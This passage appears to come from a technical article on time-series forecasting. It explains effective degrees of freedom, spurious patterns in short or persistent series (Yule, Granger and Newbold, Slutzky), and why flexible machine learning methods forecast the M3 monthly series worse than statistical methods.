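In the six-row table, after subtracting each column's mean, the squared singular values are 66.4 and 17.8. The larger value belongs to the direction in which both lags are high or low together. With $\lambda = 20$, the fit keeps 77% of that direction and 47% of the other, so the two lags use 1.24 degrees of freedom instead of 2. The constant, which analysts usually leave unpenalised, uses one more. The lags' contribution to variance falls faster, from $2\sigma^2/n$ to $0.81\sigma^2/n$, because it depends on the squares of these fractions,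 but the penalty adds some bias.

Stopping the fitting process early has a similar effect. Gradient descent starts with every coefficient at zero and repeatedly takes a small step in the direction that lowers the in-sample error fastest. It fits the directions with the most variation first. Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani (2018), in *A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares*, analyse the limit of infinitely small steps, where the fraction of the least-squares fit reached by time $t$ is

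$$1 - \exp(-t\,d_j^2/n)$$

Ali and colleagues match this to ridge regression by setting $t = n/\lambda$. In the six-row example, the fractions at that time are 96% and 59%, which gives 1.55 degrees of freedom. The two methods differ, but they prove that the expected squared error of the early-stopped coefficients is at most 1.69 times that of the matching ridge coefficients. *On Regularization via Early Stopping for Least Squares Regression* (2024) covers ordinary steps with any schedule of step sizes and shows that the early-stopped solution solves a ridge problem in which each direction can have its own penalty.

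These proofs apply to linear least squares, but a neural network's effective degrees of freedom are also easy to work out before training and after an exact fit. Before training, the weights are random numbers unrelated to the outcomes, so a network of any size has zero effective degrees of freedom. If training continues until the network fits every row exactly, each fitted value equals its outcome, and the network has $n$ effective degrees of freedom. Training a network with a million weights on 100 rows can therefore raise its effective degrees of freedom from 0 to 100 without changing the number of weights.

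Gao and Jojic (2016), in *Degrees of Freedom in Deep Neural Networks*, estimated the effective degrees of freedom of trained networks by slightly changing the outcomes, retraining and measuring how far the predictions moved. On some real datasets, the networks had several orders of magnitude fewer effective degrees of freedom than weights. Among networks with the same number of weights, deeper ones had fewer degrees of freedom. Zhou and Landsittel (2026), in *Measuring Neural Network Complexity via Effective Degrees of Freedom*, adapt the approach to small networks with yes-or-no outcomes and argue that complexity does not grow in proportion to the number of hidden units. Both papers study classification, so their figures don't transfer directly to forecasting, but they suggest that the number of weights in the network used by Makridakis and colleagues, 78, is a poor measure of its flexibility.

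### A sine curve with one parameter

The opposite mismatch is possible too. Boué (2019), in *Real numbers, data science and chaos*, gives a smooth formula with one adjustable number, $\alpha$, that can come as close as desired to any list of values scaled to lie between 0 and 1:

$$f_\alpha(x) = \sin^2\!\left(2^{x\tau}\arcsin\sqrt{\alpha}\right)$$

Here $x$ is the position in the list and $\tau$ is a fixed whole number that sets the precision.

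The formula stores the data in the digits of $\alpha$. Boué transforms each value, writes it in binary with $\tau$ digits and joins the results into one long number. Multiplying a binary number by $2^\tau$ shifts its digits $\tau$ places to the left, so moving one step along the list brings the next value to the front. Because the formula uses a sine function, its curve is smooth and the shifting is not visible.

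Boué fitted 95 daily values of the S&P 500 share index in this way, using eight binary digits for each, so the single parameter needed about 230 decimal digits. The digits of $\alpha$ contain no data beyond the 95th day, so the forecasts after that jump about at random within the range of the earlier values. Because the curve follows every observation almost exactly, it has about 95 effective degrees of freedom, which describes its behaviour much better than its parameter count of one.

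The curve has great expressive power because its functional form includes a very wide range of rules. Expressive power makes overfitting possible, but flexibility also depends on the fitting procedure. Least squares and ridge regression can search the same set of linear rules and still have different effective degrees of freedom. Patil and colleagues contrast effective degrees of freedom with measures of complexity that describe only the set of rules.

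### Averaging many deep trees

A regression tree with ten leaves predicts ten averages, but it can have more than ten effective degrees of freedom because it also searches for the best places to cut, and those cuts follow the noise. Mentch and Zhou (2019), in *Randomization as Regularization*, estimated the effective degrees of freedom of random forests in simulations and found totals above the maximum number of leaves per tree. The totals rose when trees could grow more leaves and when each cut could be chosen from a larger share of the inputs.

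In a random forest whose trees are grown until every leaf holds one row, each tree uses a random resample that includes a given row with a probability of about 63%. The tree fits the rows in its resample exactly, and its predictions for the other rows are unrelated to those rows' noise. A tree grown on a resample of 100 rows therefore has about 63 effective degrees of freedom. Averaging the trees' predictions averages their covariances with the observed values, so a forest of 1,000 such trees also has about 63.

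However, the forest usually forecasts better than the single tree. *Why do Random Forests Work?* (Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar, 2024) explains that, at a new input, each full-depth tree copies the outcome of one training row, but the row often differs between trees, so the forest averages several outcomes. In the paper's simulations with 500 training rows and five inputs, adding trees never increased the error on new inputs, while the covariance measure stayed almost the same. A forest can follow the noise closely at the training rows and still be fairly smooth between them.

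Reducing flexibility helps most when the noise is strong relative to the signal. Mentch and Zhou compared forests limited to a third of the inputs at each split with forests that could use all of them. The restricted forests had their largest advantage when the signal was weak, and the unrestricted ones eventually did better as it strengthened.

### Long memory with few parameters

Looking further back in a series makes a forecasting rule more flexible only if the analyst estimates the weights on past values separately. A linear autoregression needs a separate coefficient for each earlier value it uses. Simple exponential smoothing uses the entire history, but a single parameter sets all the weights, so changing one means changing the rest according to the same formula. Versions with a trend and a seasonal pattern use two or three smoothing parameters.

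The count also includes the starting values of the recursion. The simple version needs a starting level. A monthly version with a trend and seasonality needs a starting level, a starting slope and 12 seasonal values, of which 11 are free once their average is fixed. With the three smoothing parameters, that makes 16 quantities, or roughly one for every two observations in a three-year series.

Starting values matter most when the series is short and the smoothing is slow. After 20 observations, the starting level still has 12% of the weight if each new observation gets a weight of 0.1, but less than one millionth if each gets 0.5. Some software sets the starting values from the first few observations instead of estimating them jointly, but those values still contain noise.

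### Limits of the measure

The definition of effective degrees of freedom holds the inputs fixed while the outcomes change, which is impossible in an autoregression because most outcomes are also lags in later rows. Ing and Wei show that, for linear rules fitted to long stationary series, counting coefficients still gives the right average for the forecast error added by estimation. With nearest neighbours, a change in one lag can also alter which rows are neighbours, an effect that $n/k$ leaves out. Effective degrees of freedom are therefore best treated as approximations when the inputs are lags.

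Forecasts also use new inputs, and every method that fits its data exactly has $n$ effective degrees of freedom, however smoothly it behaves between the observations. Patil and colleagues therefore propose a version that compares a method's gap at new inputs with that of least squares on $d$ Gaussian inputs, which is

$$\sigma^2\left(\frac{d}{n} + \frac{d}{n-d-1}\right)$$

On 100 independent rows of pure noise with variance σ², a one-neighbour rule has no in-sample error. Its expected squared error at a new input is 2σ², half from the noise in the new outcome and half from the noise in the neighbour's. Matching this gap between in-sample and new-input error gives 58 degrees of freedom. A rule that also fits every row exactly, but averages ten rows equally at new inputs, has only 41. This version of degrees of freedom can therefore distinguish between rules that fit exactly, which matters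 for models with more parameters than observations, but it too assumes independent rows.

Choosing between simple models can use more effective degrees of freedom than fitting a larger model that contains them. Janson and colleagues consider two observations, each with a true mean of 10,000 and a noise variance of 1. Their model matches one observation and predicts zero for the other, picking whichever option fits better. A tiny amount of noise therefore decides which fitted value is about 10,000 and which is zero. In a simulation, this model had about 5,630 effective degrees of freedom, although matching both observations would use only two. The large number reflects a real gap between in-sample error and error on new outcomes, but that gap is tiny compared with the model's total squared error of about 100 million.

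A less extreme example has 50 observations and 15 variables. For several subset sizes, choosing the best subset used more degrees of freedom than including all 15 variables. Janson and colleagues tried a few simulated datasets before finding this one, so it may not be typical. It does show that an analyst who searches for the best few lags cannot assume that the search adds no degrees of freedom.

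### Assumptions in place of data

A restrictive form reduces flexibility by supplying information that the analyst would otherwise have to get from the data. In ridge regression, this information is equivalent to extra data. A penalty of $\lambda$ gives the same coefficients as least squares on a table with $p$ invented rows added, one for each lag. In each row, that lag equals $\sqrt\lambda$, and the other lags and the outcome are zero. With $\lambda = 20$ and two lags, the analyst has in effect added two observations in which a lagged value of about 4.5 had no effect on the outcome.

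These invented rows help when the true coefficients are small. If the coefficients all vary around zero with the same variance, a calculation by Ali and colleagues implies that the best $\lambda$ is the noise variance divided by the variance of the coefficients. A penalty of 20 would suit a noise variance of 5 and coefficients with a typical size of 0.5, but it would shrink larger coefficients too much. If $\lambda$ stays fixed as the series grows, the real rows gradually outweigh the invented ones and the bias fades.

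The bias from a wrong functional form does not fade. Suppose a monthly series has a stable seasonal pattern and no other predictable movement. One analyst estimates a separate average for each month, which takes 12 coefficients and can represent any seasonal pattern. Another assumes a smooth wave with one peak a year, which takes three coefficients, including the constant. If the true pattern is only roughly a wave, the second model might have a squared bias of 0.1σ². Calendar months repeat exactly, so the fixed-input formulas apply to whole years of data:

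| Years of data | Expected error, wave | Expected error, monthly averages |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.18σ² | 1.33σ² |
| 30 | 1.11σ² | 1.03σ² |

With three years of data, the wave forecasts better even though it is wrong, because its assumption replaces nine coefficients that would be estimated poorly from so few observations. With 30 years, estimating those coefficients adds little error, and most of the wave's excess error is bias that more data cannot remove.

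Flexible methods make assumptions too, since past data alone do not determine a forecast for new inputs. Nearest neighbours, for example, assume that similar lags lead to similar outcomes. But their assumptions are weak, so they have much more to learn from the series. Januschowski and colleagues trained a recurrent neural network, which carries a running summary of the series from step to step, on noise whose spread rose and fell in a regular cycle. It learned the cycle from a million observations without being told its form or length. An analyst who already knew that the spread followed a sine wave would have had to estimate only its height, frequency and timing.

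## Patterns that appear by chance in short series

A flexible method can fit coincidences in a small sample. These patterns are called spurious structure because the process behind the series does not have them. They appear even in pure noise and are harder to recognise when neighbouring values are related.

### Pure noise

The autocorrelation of a series at lag $k$ is the correlation between values $k$ steps apart. In pure noise it is zero at every lag, but sample autocorrelations vary around zero with a standard deviation of about $1/\sqrt n$. About 95% of them therefore lie within $\pm 1.96/\sqrt n$, which is ±0.28 for 50 observations.

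An analyst with monthly data will usually look at 12 lags or more. If the series has no real pattern, the sample autocorrelation at each lag has a 5% chance of falling outside the 95% band. If the lags are independent, the chance that at least one of 12 falls outside is $1 - 0.95^{12}$, or 46%. This chance is no lower for a long series, but the false patterns are smaller. The largest of 12 sample autocorrelations is typically about 0.27 in size with 50 observations and 0.09 with 500. A model using that lag alone would seem to explain 7% of the variation in the shorter series and less than 1% in the longer one.

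Yule (1926), in *Why do we Sometimes get Nonsense-Correlations between Time-Series?*, calculated ten autocorrelations for each of six series of 100 random numbers. Theory predicts that 16 of the 60 results would be between one and two standard errors from zero and 3 would be further away. Yule found 13 and none, slightly fewer large autocorrelations than expected. The largest in magnitude was −0.19.

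Several inputs together can fit noise much better than any single lag. Suppose an analyst regresses 30 values of pure noise on ten unrelated noise inputs. Fitting the constant leaves 29 degrees of freedom, and the inputs use ten of them, so the expected R², the share of variation that the model appears to explain, is 10/29, or 0.34. With Gaussian inputs, the model's expected squared error on new data is 1.61σ², where σ² is the noise variance, compared with 1.03σ² for forecasting the sample mean.

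A more flexible functional form raises the apparent fit even with the same inputs. With five lags and 50 rows of noise, a linear model has an expected R² of about 0.10. A quadratic model in the same lags has 21 coefficients and an expected R² of about 0.41. A cubic model has 56 coefficients, more than the number of rows, so it fits the noise exactly.

Seasonal patterns also appear in noise. Fitting a separate mean for each month to three years of monthly noise explains, on average, 11/35 (31%) of the variation. According to the textbook chapter *Know your time series*, an analyst with too little data is much more likely to detect seasonality that does not exist than to miss seasonality that does. The chapter gives 17 months as the minimum for fitting exponential smoothing with a monthly pattern, and recommends far more if the series is noisy. Trying many models and keeping the best fit makes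 such false discoveries even more likely.

### Effective sample size

Most series that people want to forecast are persistent, meaning that a high value tends to follow another high value. A persistent series contains less information about some quantities than its length suggests. Granger and Newbold (1974), in *Spurious Regressions in Econometrics*, give the example of a smooth economic series of 20 values, where a 21st value adds very little information because it is so highly correlated with the 20th.

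For the mean of a series, the loss is easy to calculate. Suppose that values $k$ steps apart have a correlation of $\rho^k$, as they do in an autoregression with one lag and a coefficient of $\rho$. If the series has variance $s^2$, the variance of its sample mean is the average covariance over all pairs of observations:

$$\text{Var}(\bar y) = \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} s^2\rho^{|i-j|} \approx \frac{s^2}{n}\left(1 + 2\rho + 2\rho^2 + \dots\right) = \frac{s^2}{n}\cdot\frac{1+\rho}{1-\rho}$$

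The approximation ignores the fact that observations near the ends of the series have fewer neighbours. The mean of $n$ independent observations would have a variance of $s^2/n$, so the effective sample size is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = n\,\frac{1-\rho}{1+\rho}$$

With $\rho = 0.8$, 100 observations determine the mean about as well as 11 independent ones would.

Analysts sometimes apply this discount to everything they estimate from a persistent series, which is a mistake. Granger and Newbold quote a formula from Kendall for the correlation between two unrelated series with coefficients $\phi$ and $\phi^*$. The variance of the sample correlation is approximately

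$$\frac{1}{n}\cdot\frac{1+\phi\phi^*}{1-\phi\phi^*}$$

If the coefficients $\phi$ and $\phi^*$ are both 0.8, 100 pairs of observations carry about as much information as 22 independent pairs. If either series is pure noise, the product $\phi\phi^*$ is zero and no information is lost.

Persistence can even make the coefficient of an autoregression easier to estimate. In a correctly specified model with one lag, the variance of the estimated coefficient is the noise variance divided by $n$ times the variance of the series. A persistent series wanders further from its mean, with a variance of $\sigma^2/(1-\phi^2)$, so the variance of the estimate is about

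$$\frac{1-\phi^2}{n}$$

With 100 observations, the standard deviation of the estimated autoregressive coefficient is 0.10 when the true coefficient is zero and 0.06 when it is 0.8. A series of pure noise would need about 278 observations to reach 0.06. When the true coefficient is 0.8, 100 observations give as much precision as 11 independent observations for the mean, 22 for a correlation with a similar series and 278 for the coefficient.

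Persistence barely changes how much estimation error adds to the expected squared error of a one-step forecast. In a more persistent series, the error in the coefficient is smaller, but the model multiplies it by a lagged value that is typically further from the mean, so it still adds about σ²/n. An error in the estimated mean also adds only σ²/n, because a one-step forecast from a persistent series depends mostly on the last observation. Forecasts far into the future settle at the estimated mean, however, so they include the full error in that estimate. With a coefficient of 0.8 and 100 observations, that error adds 0.25σ² instead of 0.01σ².

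### Bias in the fitted coefficient

An estimated coefficient can be fairly precise and still be wrong on average. When the analyst also has to estimate the mean, the average error of a fitted first-order coefficient is approximately

$$-\frac{1+3\phi}{n}$$

If the true coefficient is 0.8 and the series has 20 values, the average estimate is 0.63, a bias of −0.17. This bias is larger than the standard deviation of the estimate, which is about 0.13. With 200 values, the bias is −0.017 and the standard deviation is 0.042.

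The bias arises because the analyst measures deviations from the sample's own mean. These deviations add up to zero, so values below the mean must offset any value above it. Yule notes that in $n$ values of pure noise, this gives any two deviations a correlation of $-1/(n-1)$. For ten values of a random walk, he calculated that if the first is one unit above the sample mean, the last is on average 0.58 units below it, even though a random walk has no tendency to return to any level.

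A short persistent series appears to return to its mean faster than it really does. If the true coefficient is 0.8, 41% of a deviation should remain after four steps, but a model with the average estimate of 0.63 predicts only 16%. Maximum likelihood, a standard way to fit such models, has the same bias in small samples. In *The Simulacrum*, Montero-Manso and Scharth (2026) removed most of this bias with neural networks trained on simulated series.

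### Unrelated series that appear related

Yule's main interest was in correlations between different series. Between 1866 and 1911, the proportion of marriages held in the Church of England and the standardised death rate both fell, with a correlation of 0.95 over the 46 years. If the true correlation were zero and the observations independent, the standard error would be 0.147, and the odds against such a result would be many millions to one. Yule considered the correlation a fluke that a much longer record would remove, and concluded that the usual standard error was "not merely wrong, but very badly wrong."

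He tested this by correlating unrelated samples of ten values each. For the random walks, he wrote numbers on the cardboard wads used in shotgun cartridges, drew them from a bag and added them up one by one. An earlier procedure had reused the same samples in many pairs, and its results varied too much from batch to batch. He also built series in which successive changes were themselves correlated, so that a rise tended to lead to another rise. Each type of series gave 600 correlations:

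| Type of series | Correlations beyond ±0.8 | Correlations beyond ±0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Pure noise | 0.7% | 0.2% |
| Random walks | 12% | 3% |
| Series with correlated changes | 58% | 37% |

A short stretch of a wandering series usually tilts up or down. Two tilted stretches are strongly correlated, positively if they tilt the same way and negatively if they tilt opposite ways. When successive changes within each series are also positively correlated, the stretches are close to straight lines, and very strong correlations between them become the most common result.

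Granger and Newbold generated 100 pairs of independent random walks, each 50 values long, and regressed one walk on the other in each pair. The usual test at the 5% level indicated a relationship in about three-quarters of the pairs. That test uses a threshold of about 2 for the test statistic, but they estimated that keeping false findings to 5% would have required a threshold of 11.2.

More inputs made the problem worse. With five unrelated random walks as inputs, the test detected a relationship in 96% of cases, and the average R² was 0.59 even after the standard correction for the number of inputs. The spurious fit came from the wandering levels of the series. When Granger and Newbold used the step-to-step changes instead, which are pure noise, the test detected a relationship in 2% to 10% of cases and the corrected R² was about zero.

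Granger and Newbold cite a real example with very few observations. Sheppard regressed British consumption on autonomous expenditure and the money stock for 1947 to 1962. The corrected R² was 0.99 in levels but −0.03 in changes. The 0.99 is very weak evidence that the variables were related. The −0.03 does not prove that they were unrelated, because a true relationship between levels can be hard to see in 16 years of changes. Granger and Newbold suggest building models with both levels and changes and comparing the results, and they do not regard differencing as a cure for every series.

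Longer series do not remove chance correlations between random walks. Even a long sample of a random walk is short in the sense that it always contains a trend as long as the sample itself. *Yule's "Nonsense Correlation" Solved!* proves that the correlation between two independent Wiener processes, the continuous version of random walks, has a standard deviation of nearly 0.5, close to the 0.51 that Yule found with ten values. In a simulation with 10,000 steps, 95% of the correlations lay between −0.83 and 0.83. The paper also cites a proof that the usual test statistics grow with the length of the series, so false findings become more common as data accumulate.

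McCallum argues in *Is the Spurious Regression Problem Spurious?* that a careful researcher would not be misled, because the residuals of these regressions are strongly autocorrelated, which is an obvious sign that the model is wrong. In several typical cases that McCallum simulated, correcting for the autocorrelation brought the rate of false findings very close to the correct level. This is reassuring for anyone who forecasts a series from its own past, because the most recent lag already accounts for most of the persistence. There is more reason to worry when a flexible method can choose inputs by how well they fit, and those inputs include time itself or other undifferenced series, because it will usually find one that happened to trend along with the target.

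### Cycles made by averaging

Averaging random numbers can produce waves that look like economic cycles. This is called the Slutsky-Yule effect (Slutsky published in English as Slutzky).

In *The Summation of Random Causes as the Source of Cyclic Processes*, Slutzky (1937) took the last digits of winning numbers in a government lottery and replaced each one with the sum of ten consecutive digits. Neighbouring sums share nine of their ten digits, so their correlation is 0.9. The correlation falls by 0.1 with each further step and reaches zero for sums ten steps apart. When Slutzky plotted part of the result beside an index of English business cycles for 1855 to 1877, the two looked very similar.

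Slutzky then summed the sums in the same way, which gave a smoother series with larger waves. After discarding small ripples, he measured 83 half-waves and found that their lengths varied about as much as those of real business cycles. The coefficient of variation was 48.6% for the half-waves and 47.0% for 93 business cycles in 12 countries.

Slutzky then took 240 points of this series, subtracted five sine waves and found that a sixth, with a period of 40 steps, matched what was left for six cycles. He thought such regularity could hardly be chance and attributed it to the links that summing creates between neighbouring values, but he did not expect it to last. In his models, waves kept a similar length for several cycles before the pattern broke down and another replaced it. He remarked that anyone with a much shorter series would be tempted to consider it strictly periodic.

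A forecaster could use little of this wave, because each value depends on only 19 consecutive digits. Values 19 or more steps apart share no digits and are independent. Half a cycle is 20 steps, so a peak does not help predict whether a trough will follow half a cycle later, even though the six cycles in the sample make this seem likely. The correlation over shorter distances is real, and a model can use it to forecast up to 18 steps ahead, but a model that has learned the sine wave will go on predicting peaks and troughs indefinitely.

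Analysts can create the same problem by smoothing a series before they model it. In a 12-month moving average of pure noise, neighbouring values have a correlation of 11/12 because they share 11 of their 12 months. A one-lag model fitted to a long series of these averages would therefore have an R² of about 0.84, but it would be useless for forecasting the original series. Smoothed values also carry far less information than the same number of independent values. For estimating the mean, 100 of Slutzky's sums of ten digits are about as informative as ten independent sums.

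### The search for a climate attractor

In the 1980s, several researchers concluded from short records that a deterministic system with only a few variables governed the climate. Such systems can produce series that look random. The best-known example is the Lorenz model, which has three equations and in which small differences in the starting point soon grow large. The states such a system settles into form its attractor. The attractor's dimension, which need not be a whole number, indicates roughly how many variables are active. If the climate had a low-dimensional attractor, a flexible model with a few lags might be able to learn the system's rule.

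The usual way to estimate the dimension starts with the same table of lags that forecasters use. Each row of $m$ values becomes a point in $m$-dimensional space. The analyst calculates $C(r)$, the share of pairs of points less than a distance $r$ apart. On an attractor of dimension $D$, this share is proportional to $r^D$ at small distances, so the slope of $\log C(r)$ against $\log r$ estimates $D$. The analyst then repeats the calculation with larger $m$. Noise spreads into every available dimension, so its slope keeps rising with $m$, while the slope for a low-dimensional system levels off at $D$.

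Nicolis and Nicolis (1984) applied this kind of analysis to an isotope record from deep-sea sediment covering the past million years and reported a climate attractor. Others followed with their own estimates. In *Search for Finite Dimensional Attractors in Atmospheric Turbulence*, Weber, Talkner and colleagues list an attractor dimension of 4.4 for the climate of the past 800,000 years and estimates from 3 to 8 for the weather.

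In *Do climatic attractors exist?*, Grassberger (1986) found no sign of an attractor in either the global climate of the past one to two million years or 7,000 years of yearly values from one location. Each value in the global record was an average over 5,000 years, so a million years gave only 200 values. According to Weber and colleagues, the small number of data points was the main objection to the original claim of an attractor.

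The mathematical physicist David Ruelle gave a simple limit on what such a record can reveal. A series of $N$ points has about $N^2/2$ pairs. To measure a slope, the analyst needs distances that differ by at least a factor of ten, and over that range $C(r)$ falls by a factor of $10^D$. The smallest share that the sample can register is a single pair, so $10^D$ cannot be much larger than $N^2$. This gives

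$$D \lesssim 2\log_{10} N$$

With 200 values, the method cannot return a dimension much above 4.6, whatever produced the series. An estimate of about 4 from a series that short may therefore reflect its length. Estimating a dimension of 8 would require at least 10,000 values. Weber and colleagues note that other theoretical limits contradict one another, so Ruelle's limit is best treated as a rough minimum requirement.

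Analysts can use surrogate data to test whether a series' autocorrelations alone could produce an apparent pattern. Surrogates are artificial series with the same autocorrelations as the original but no other structure. One method splits the original into waves of different frequencies, keeps the size of each wave, shifts each by a random amount and adds them together again. The analyst then calculates the same statistic for the original and for many surrogates. If the original's value is not unusual among them, its autocorrelations are enough to explain the pattern.

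Weber and colleagues took a similar approach to wind speed, using four records of roughly ten million values each, taken about 21 times a second. The estimated dimension never levelled off as they added lags, but it was well below what an infinitely long series of noise would give. Simulated autoregressive noise showed the same shortfall, so even ten million values were too few for noise estimates to reach their theoretical level. They ruled out an attractor with fewer than six dimensions in their data by comparing the wind with several kinds of noise.

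Surrogate tests can also detect real non-linear structure. *NoLiTiA*, a paper on a toolbox for non-linear time series analysis, tests 10,000 values from the Lorenz model against 1,000 surrogates. The test correctly rejected linearity, with a score of −2.19 against a 5% threshold of about ±1.96. That is a narrow margin for a long, simulated series from a system known to be chaotic. Other test statistics may be more sensitive, but a surrogate test on 100 noisy observations could easily miss a non-linear rule, so failing to find one in a short record does not prove that the process is linear.

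### Real patterns that change

A model can also fit well and forecast badly because the process has changed. Suppose a shop's sales peak every December until a competitor opens nearby. A model that predicts another peak will be wrong, but the peak was real when the analyst fitted the model. More data from before the competitor opened would have made the analyst more confident in this peak, but would have exposed one that had appeared by chance.

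The timing of forecast errors can help distinguish a chance pattern from a real one that later changed. Forecasts based on a chance pattern perform poorly from the first new observation, while forecasts based on a real pattern should work until the process changes. Similar series from the same period are also useful. If ten other shops in different towns had the same December peak, it is unlikely to be due to chance.

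Analysts can easily mistake sampling error for change, particularly in a short series. If a process has a constant first-order coefficient of 0.5 and an analyst fits a model to each half of 40 observations, the two estimates will differ by more than 0.3 in about a quarter of such samples. Slutzky's waves seemed to pass from one regime to another, although the lottery digits behind them followed the same rule throughout. He observed that when the two halves of a series show different cycles, a believer in strict cycles can always suppose that a new cycle has replaced the old one. He added that real series are seldom long enough to test that explanation.

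## Close fits and poor forecasts on real series

If flexible methods lose accuracy by fitting noise, the methods that fit short series most closely should often forecast them worst. In 2018, Makridakis and colleagues recorded the in-sample and forecast errors of 18 methods on 1,045 real series. Their results mostly match this prediction, although overfitting alone cannot explain them. Cerqueira and colleagues then tested whether machine learning methods would catch up on longer series.

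### Eighteen methods on 1,045 series

The series came from the M3 competition, a forecasting contest whose results appeared in 2000. Most of its 3,003 series describe businesses or economies. Makridakis and colleagues took the longest monthly series, fitted each method to all but the last 18 months, then forecast those months. In the main test the forecasts were one step ahead, so a method predicting the tenth held-out month could use the actual values of the first nine.

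Published figures for the length of these series disagree. The 2018 study gives 81 to 126 months, while Cerqueira and colleagues give 66 to 144. The upper limits agree once the 18 held-out months are added to the 126 used for fitting. Makridakis, Spiliotis and colleagues (2022), in *Statistical, Machine Learning and Deep Learning forecasting methods*, report that the chosen series had more than 80 observations for fitting, so the full series must be 99 to 144 months long. The figure of 66 probably describes all the monthly series in M3, including shorter ones that the 2018 study left out.

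The eight statistical methods included Naive 2, which is the naive forecast with a seasonal adjustment, and several kinds of exponential smoothing. The ARIMA and ETS procedures each automatically selected one model for each series from their own family, which for ETS is exponential smoothing. The Theta method, which had the lowest average sMAPE in M3, combines a trend line with exponential smoothing.

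The multilayer perceptron (MLP), one of the ten machine learning methods, was the network with one hidden layer described earlier. The Bayesian network had the same structure, but its training included assumptions about the likely size of its weights. A radial basis function (RBF) network adds up bump-shaped functions centred on different combinations of lags. Kernel regression averages past outcomes, giving more weight to rows with similar lags. Support vector regression fits a smooth curve while ignoring small errors. A long short-term memory network (LSTM) is a recurrent network with gates that control how much information it keeps from earlier steps.

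Makridakis and colleagues measured fit by dividing the mean squared in-sample error by the square of the series' mean. A value of 2.30% corresponds to a typical miss of about 15% of the mean. These are the results for all ten machine learning methods and three of the statistical ones:

| Method | In-sample error (%) | One-step sMAPE (%) | One-step MASE |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETS | 2.30 | 7.12 | 0.47 |
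| ARIMA | 2.59 | 7.19 | 0.47 |
| Bayesian network | 2.11 | 8.17 | 0.53 |
| MLP | 2.11 | 8.39 | 0.55 |
| Naive 2 | 3.66 | 8.58 | 0.56 |
| Support vector regression | 2.11 | 8.88 | 0.61 |
| Gaussian process | 2.09 | 9.14 | 0.62 |
| Recurrent network | 1.98 | 9.48 | 0.54 |
| Kernel regression | 1.80 | 9.49 | 0.67 |
| RBF network | 1.66 | 9.57 | 0.71 |
| Regression tree (CART) | 1.74 | 10.28 | 0.74 |
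| Nearest neighbours | 3.30 | 11.49 | 0.80 |
| LSTM | 1.84 | 11.67 | 0.72 |

The other five statistical methods had in-sample errors of 2.32% to 2.38% and forecast errors of 7.19% to 7.32%.

ARIMA fitted the past less closely than nine of the ten machine learning methods but forecast better than all ten. Excluding nearest neighbours, the four machine learning methods with the closest fits (the RBF network, the tree, kernel regression and the LSTM) had the four largest forecast errors by both sMAPE and MASE. Naive 2 had the loosest fit of all because it estimates only a seasonal pattern, but its sMAPE was lower than that of eight machine learning methods. The best forecasts came from methods with moderate in-sample errors, as the bias-variance trade-off would suggest.

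The two recurrent networks both used three lags and six hidden units and trained for 500 passes through the data, but an LSTM unit has four times as many sets of weights as a simple recurrent unit. If the lags enter one at a time, the LSTM has 199 weights and the simple network has 55. The LSTM fitted the past more closely, but its forecast sMAPE was more than two points higher.

### How much overfitting explains

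The largest MLP, with five lags and 11 hidden units, had 78 weights, but a series with 81 months for fitting gave it only 76 rows. Some networks were smaller because the procedure chose the number of lags for each series by repeatedly fitting on nine-tenths of the data and checking on the rest. A network with one lag had three hidden units and ten weights.

The MLP's in-sample error was 8% below ETS's, which suggests that it used far fewer than 78 degrees of freedom. If the two methods captured the same real patterns, the MLP used roughly eight more effective degrees of freedom per 100 rows than ETS. According to the formulas for linear models, that should make its typical error on new data about 4% larger, but its sMAPE was 18% higher. The same calculation for the LSTM gives about 20 extra degrees of freedom and a typical error about 10% larger, but its sMAPE was 64% higher.

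This calculation is rough. A network that misses some real patterns must fit more noise to reach the same in-sample error, so the true overfitting could be greater. The two columns also use different error measures, so the table doesn't directly show the gap between in-sample and out-of-sample error. Still, the numbers are hard to explain by overfitting alone, especially for the LSTM.

Makridakis and colleagues suspected that the MLP lacked a good rule for when to stop training. Training ran for at most 500 iterations, and they point out that overfitting might start after a few iterations on one series and after several hundred on another. ARIMA's selection procedure, in contrast, penalised extra coefficients through AIC. They also trained 100 MLPs from different random starting weights and combined their forecasts, but the gain was negligible. Combining forecasts cancels errors caused by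 the starting weights, but not errors caused by coincidences in the sample, because all the networks were trained on the same data.

Nearest neighbours forecast badly, but it also fitted the data badly, and overfitted models normally fit closely. It used two to ten neighbours, which on 100 rows gives 10 to 50 effective degrees of freedom. With that much flexibility, it should have had a lower in-sample error than exponential smoothing unless it was missing real patterns. The software may be partly responsible, because the study names a function from R's "class" package, which is built for classification and picks an outcome by majority vote instead of averaging.

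Implementation clearly affected other methods too. In 2010, Ahmed and colleagues tested eight of the machine learning methods on the same series. Their RBF network had an sMAPE of 15.79%, compared with 9.57% in the 2018 study. That difference is much larger than the gap between the MLP and ARIMA.

The choice of preprocessing was just as important. Makridakis and colleagues tried ten options for the MLP, and its sMAPE ranged from 7.96% to 11.87%. Removing the seasonal pattern helped considerably, while differencing the series made the forecasts worse. They compared the options on the held-out months, which favours the MLP, and applied the one with the lowest MASE to every other machine learning method, whether or not it suited that method. Choosing by sMAPE would have given the MLP a score of 7.96%, still worse than every statistical method except Naive 2.

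A reader of the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog also objected that Makridakis and colleagues had chosen statistical methods for their success in M3 and then tested them on M3 series. The objection is fair, but this selection probably accounts for little of the gap. Two of those methods, simple exponential smoothing and Holt's version with a trend, had done slightly worse in M3 than the neural network entered in the competition. ETS, the most accurate method in the one-step test, uses a procedure published after M3. The same reader noted that some of the neural network software seemed to date from 1995, which is a better reason to doubt that the networks performed as well as they could.

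#### Trees that can follow a trend

Results for regression trees show how much preprocessing can change the measured accuracy of a flexible method. In *Automated univariate time series forecasting with regression trees*, Martínez and Frías (2026) fitted a separate tree to each of 23,000 yearly series from the M4 competition, using five lags. A plain tree had an average MASE of 7.90. In about 76% of the series, held-out values fell outside the historical range, where a tree cannot forecast.

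To fix this, they subtract the mean of the five lags from both the lags and the value to predict, then add it back after forecasting. This reduced the tree's average MASE to 3.39, slightly better than ARIMA (3.40) and exponential smoothing (3.44). A random forest with the same adjustment did better still, at 3.17. More than half of the plain tree's error therefore came from its inability to follow a trend and had little to do with fitting noise.

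On the shortest series, the adjusted tree has almost no flexibility. By default, the software splits a group only if it contains at least 20 rows. A series with 24 or fewer observations gives at most 19 rows, so the tree cannot split. It forecasts the mean of the last five values plus a constant. If the series rises by the same amount each year, the constant is three times that increase and the forecast is exactly right. The tree has to estimate only the constant because the adjustment already accounts for the trend.

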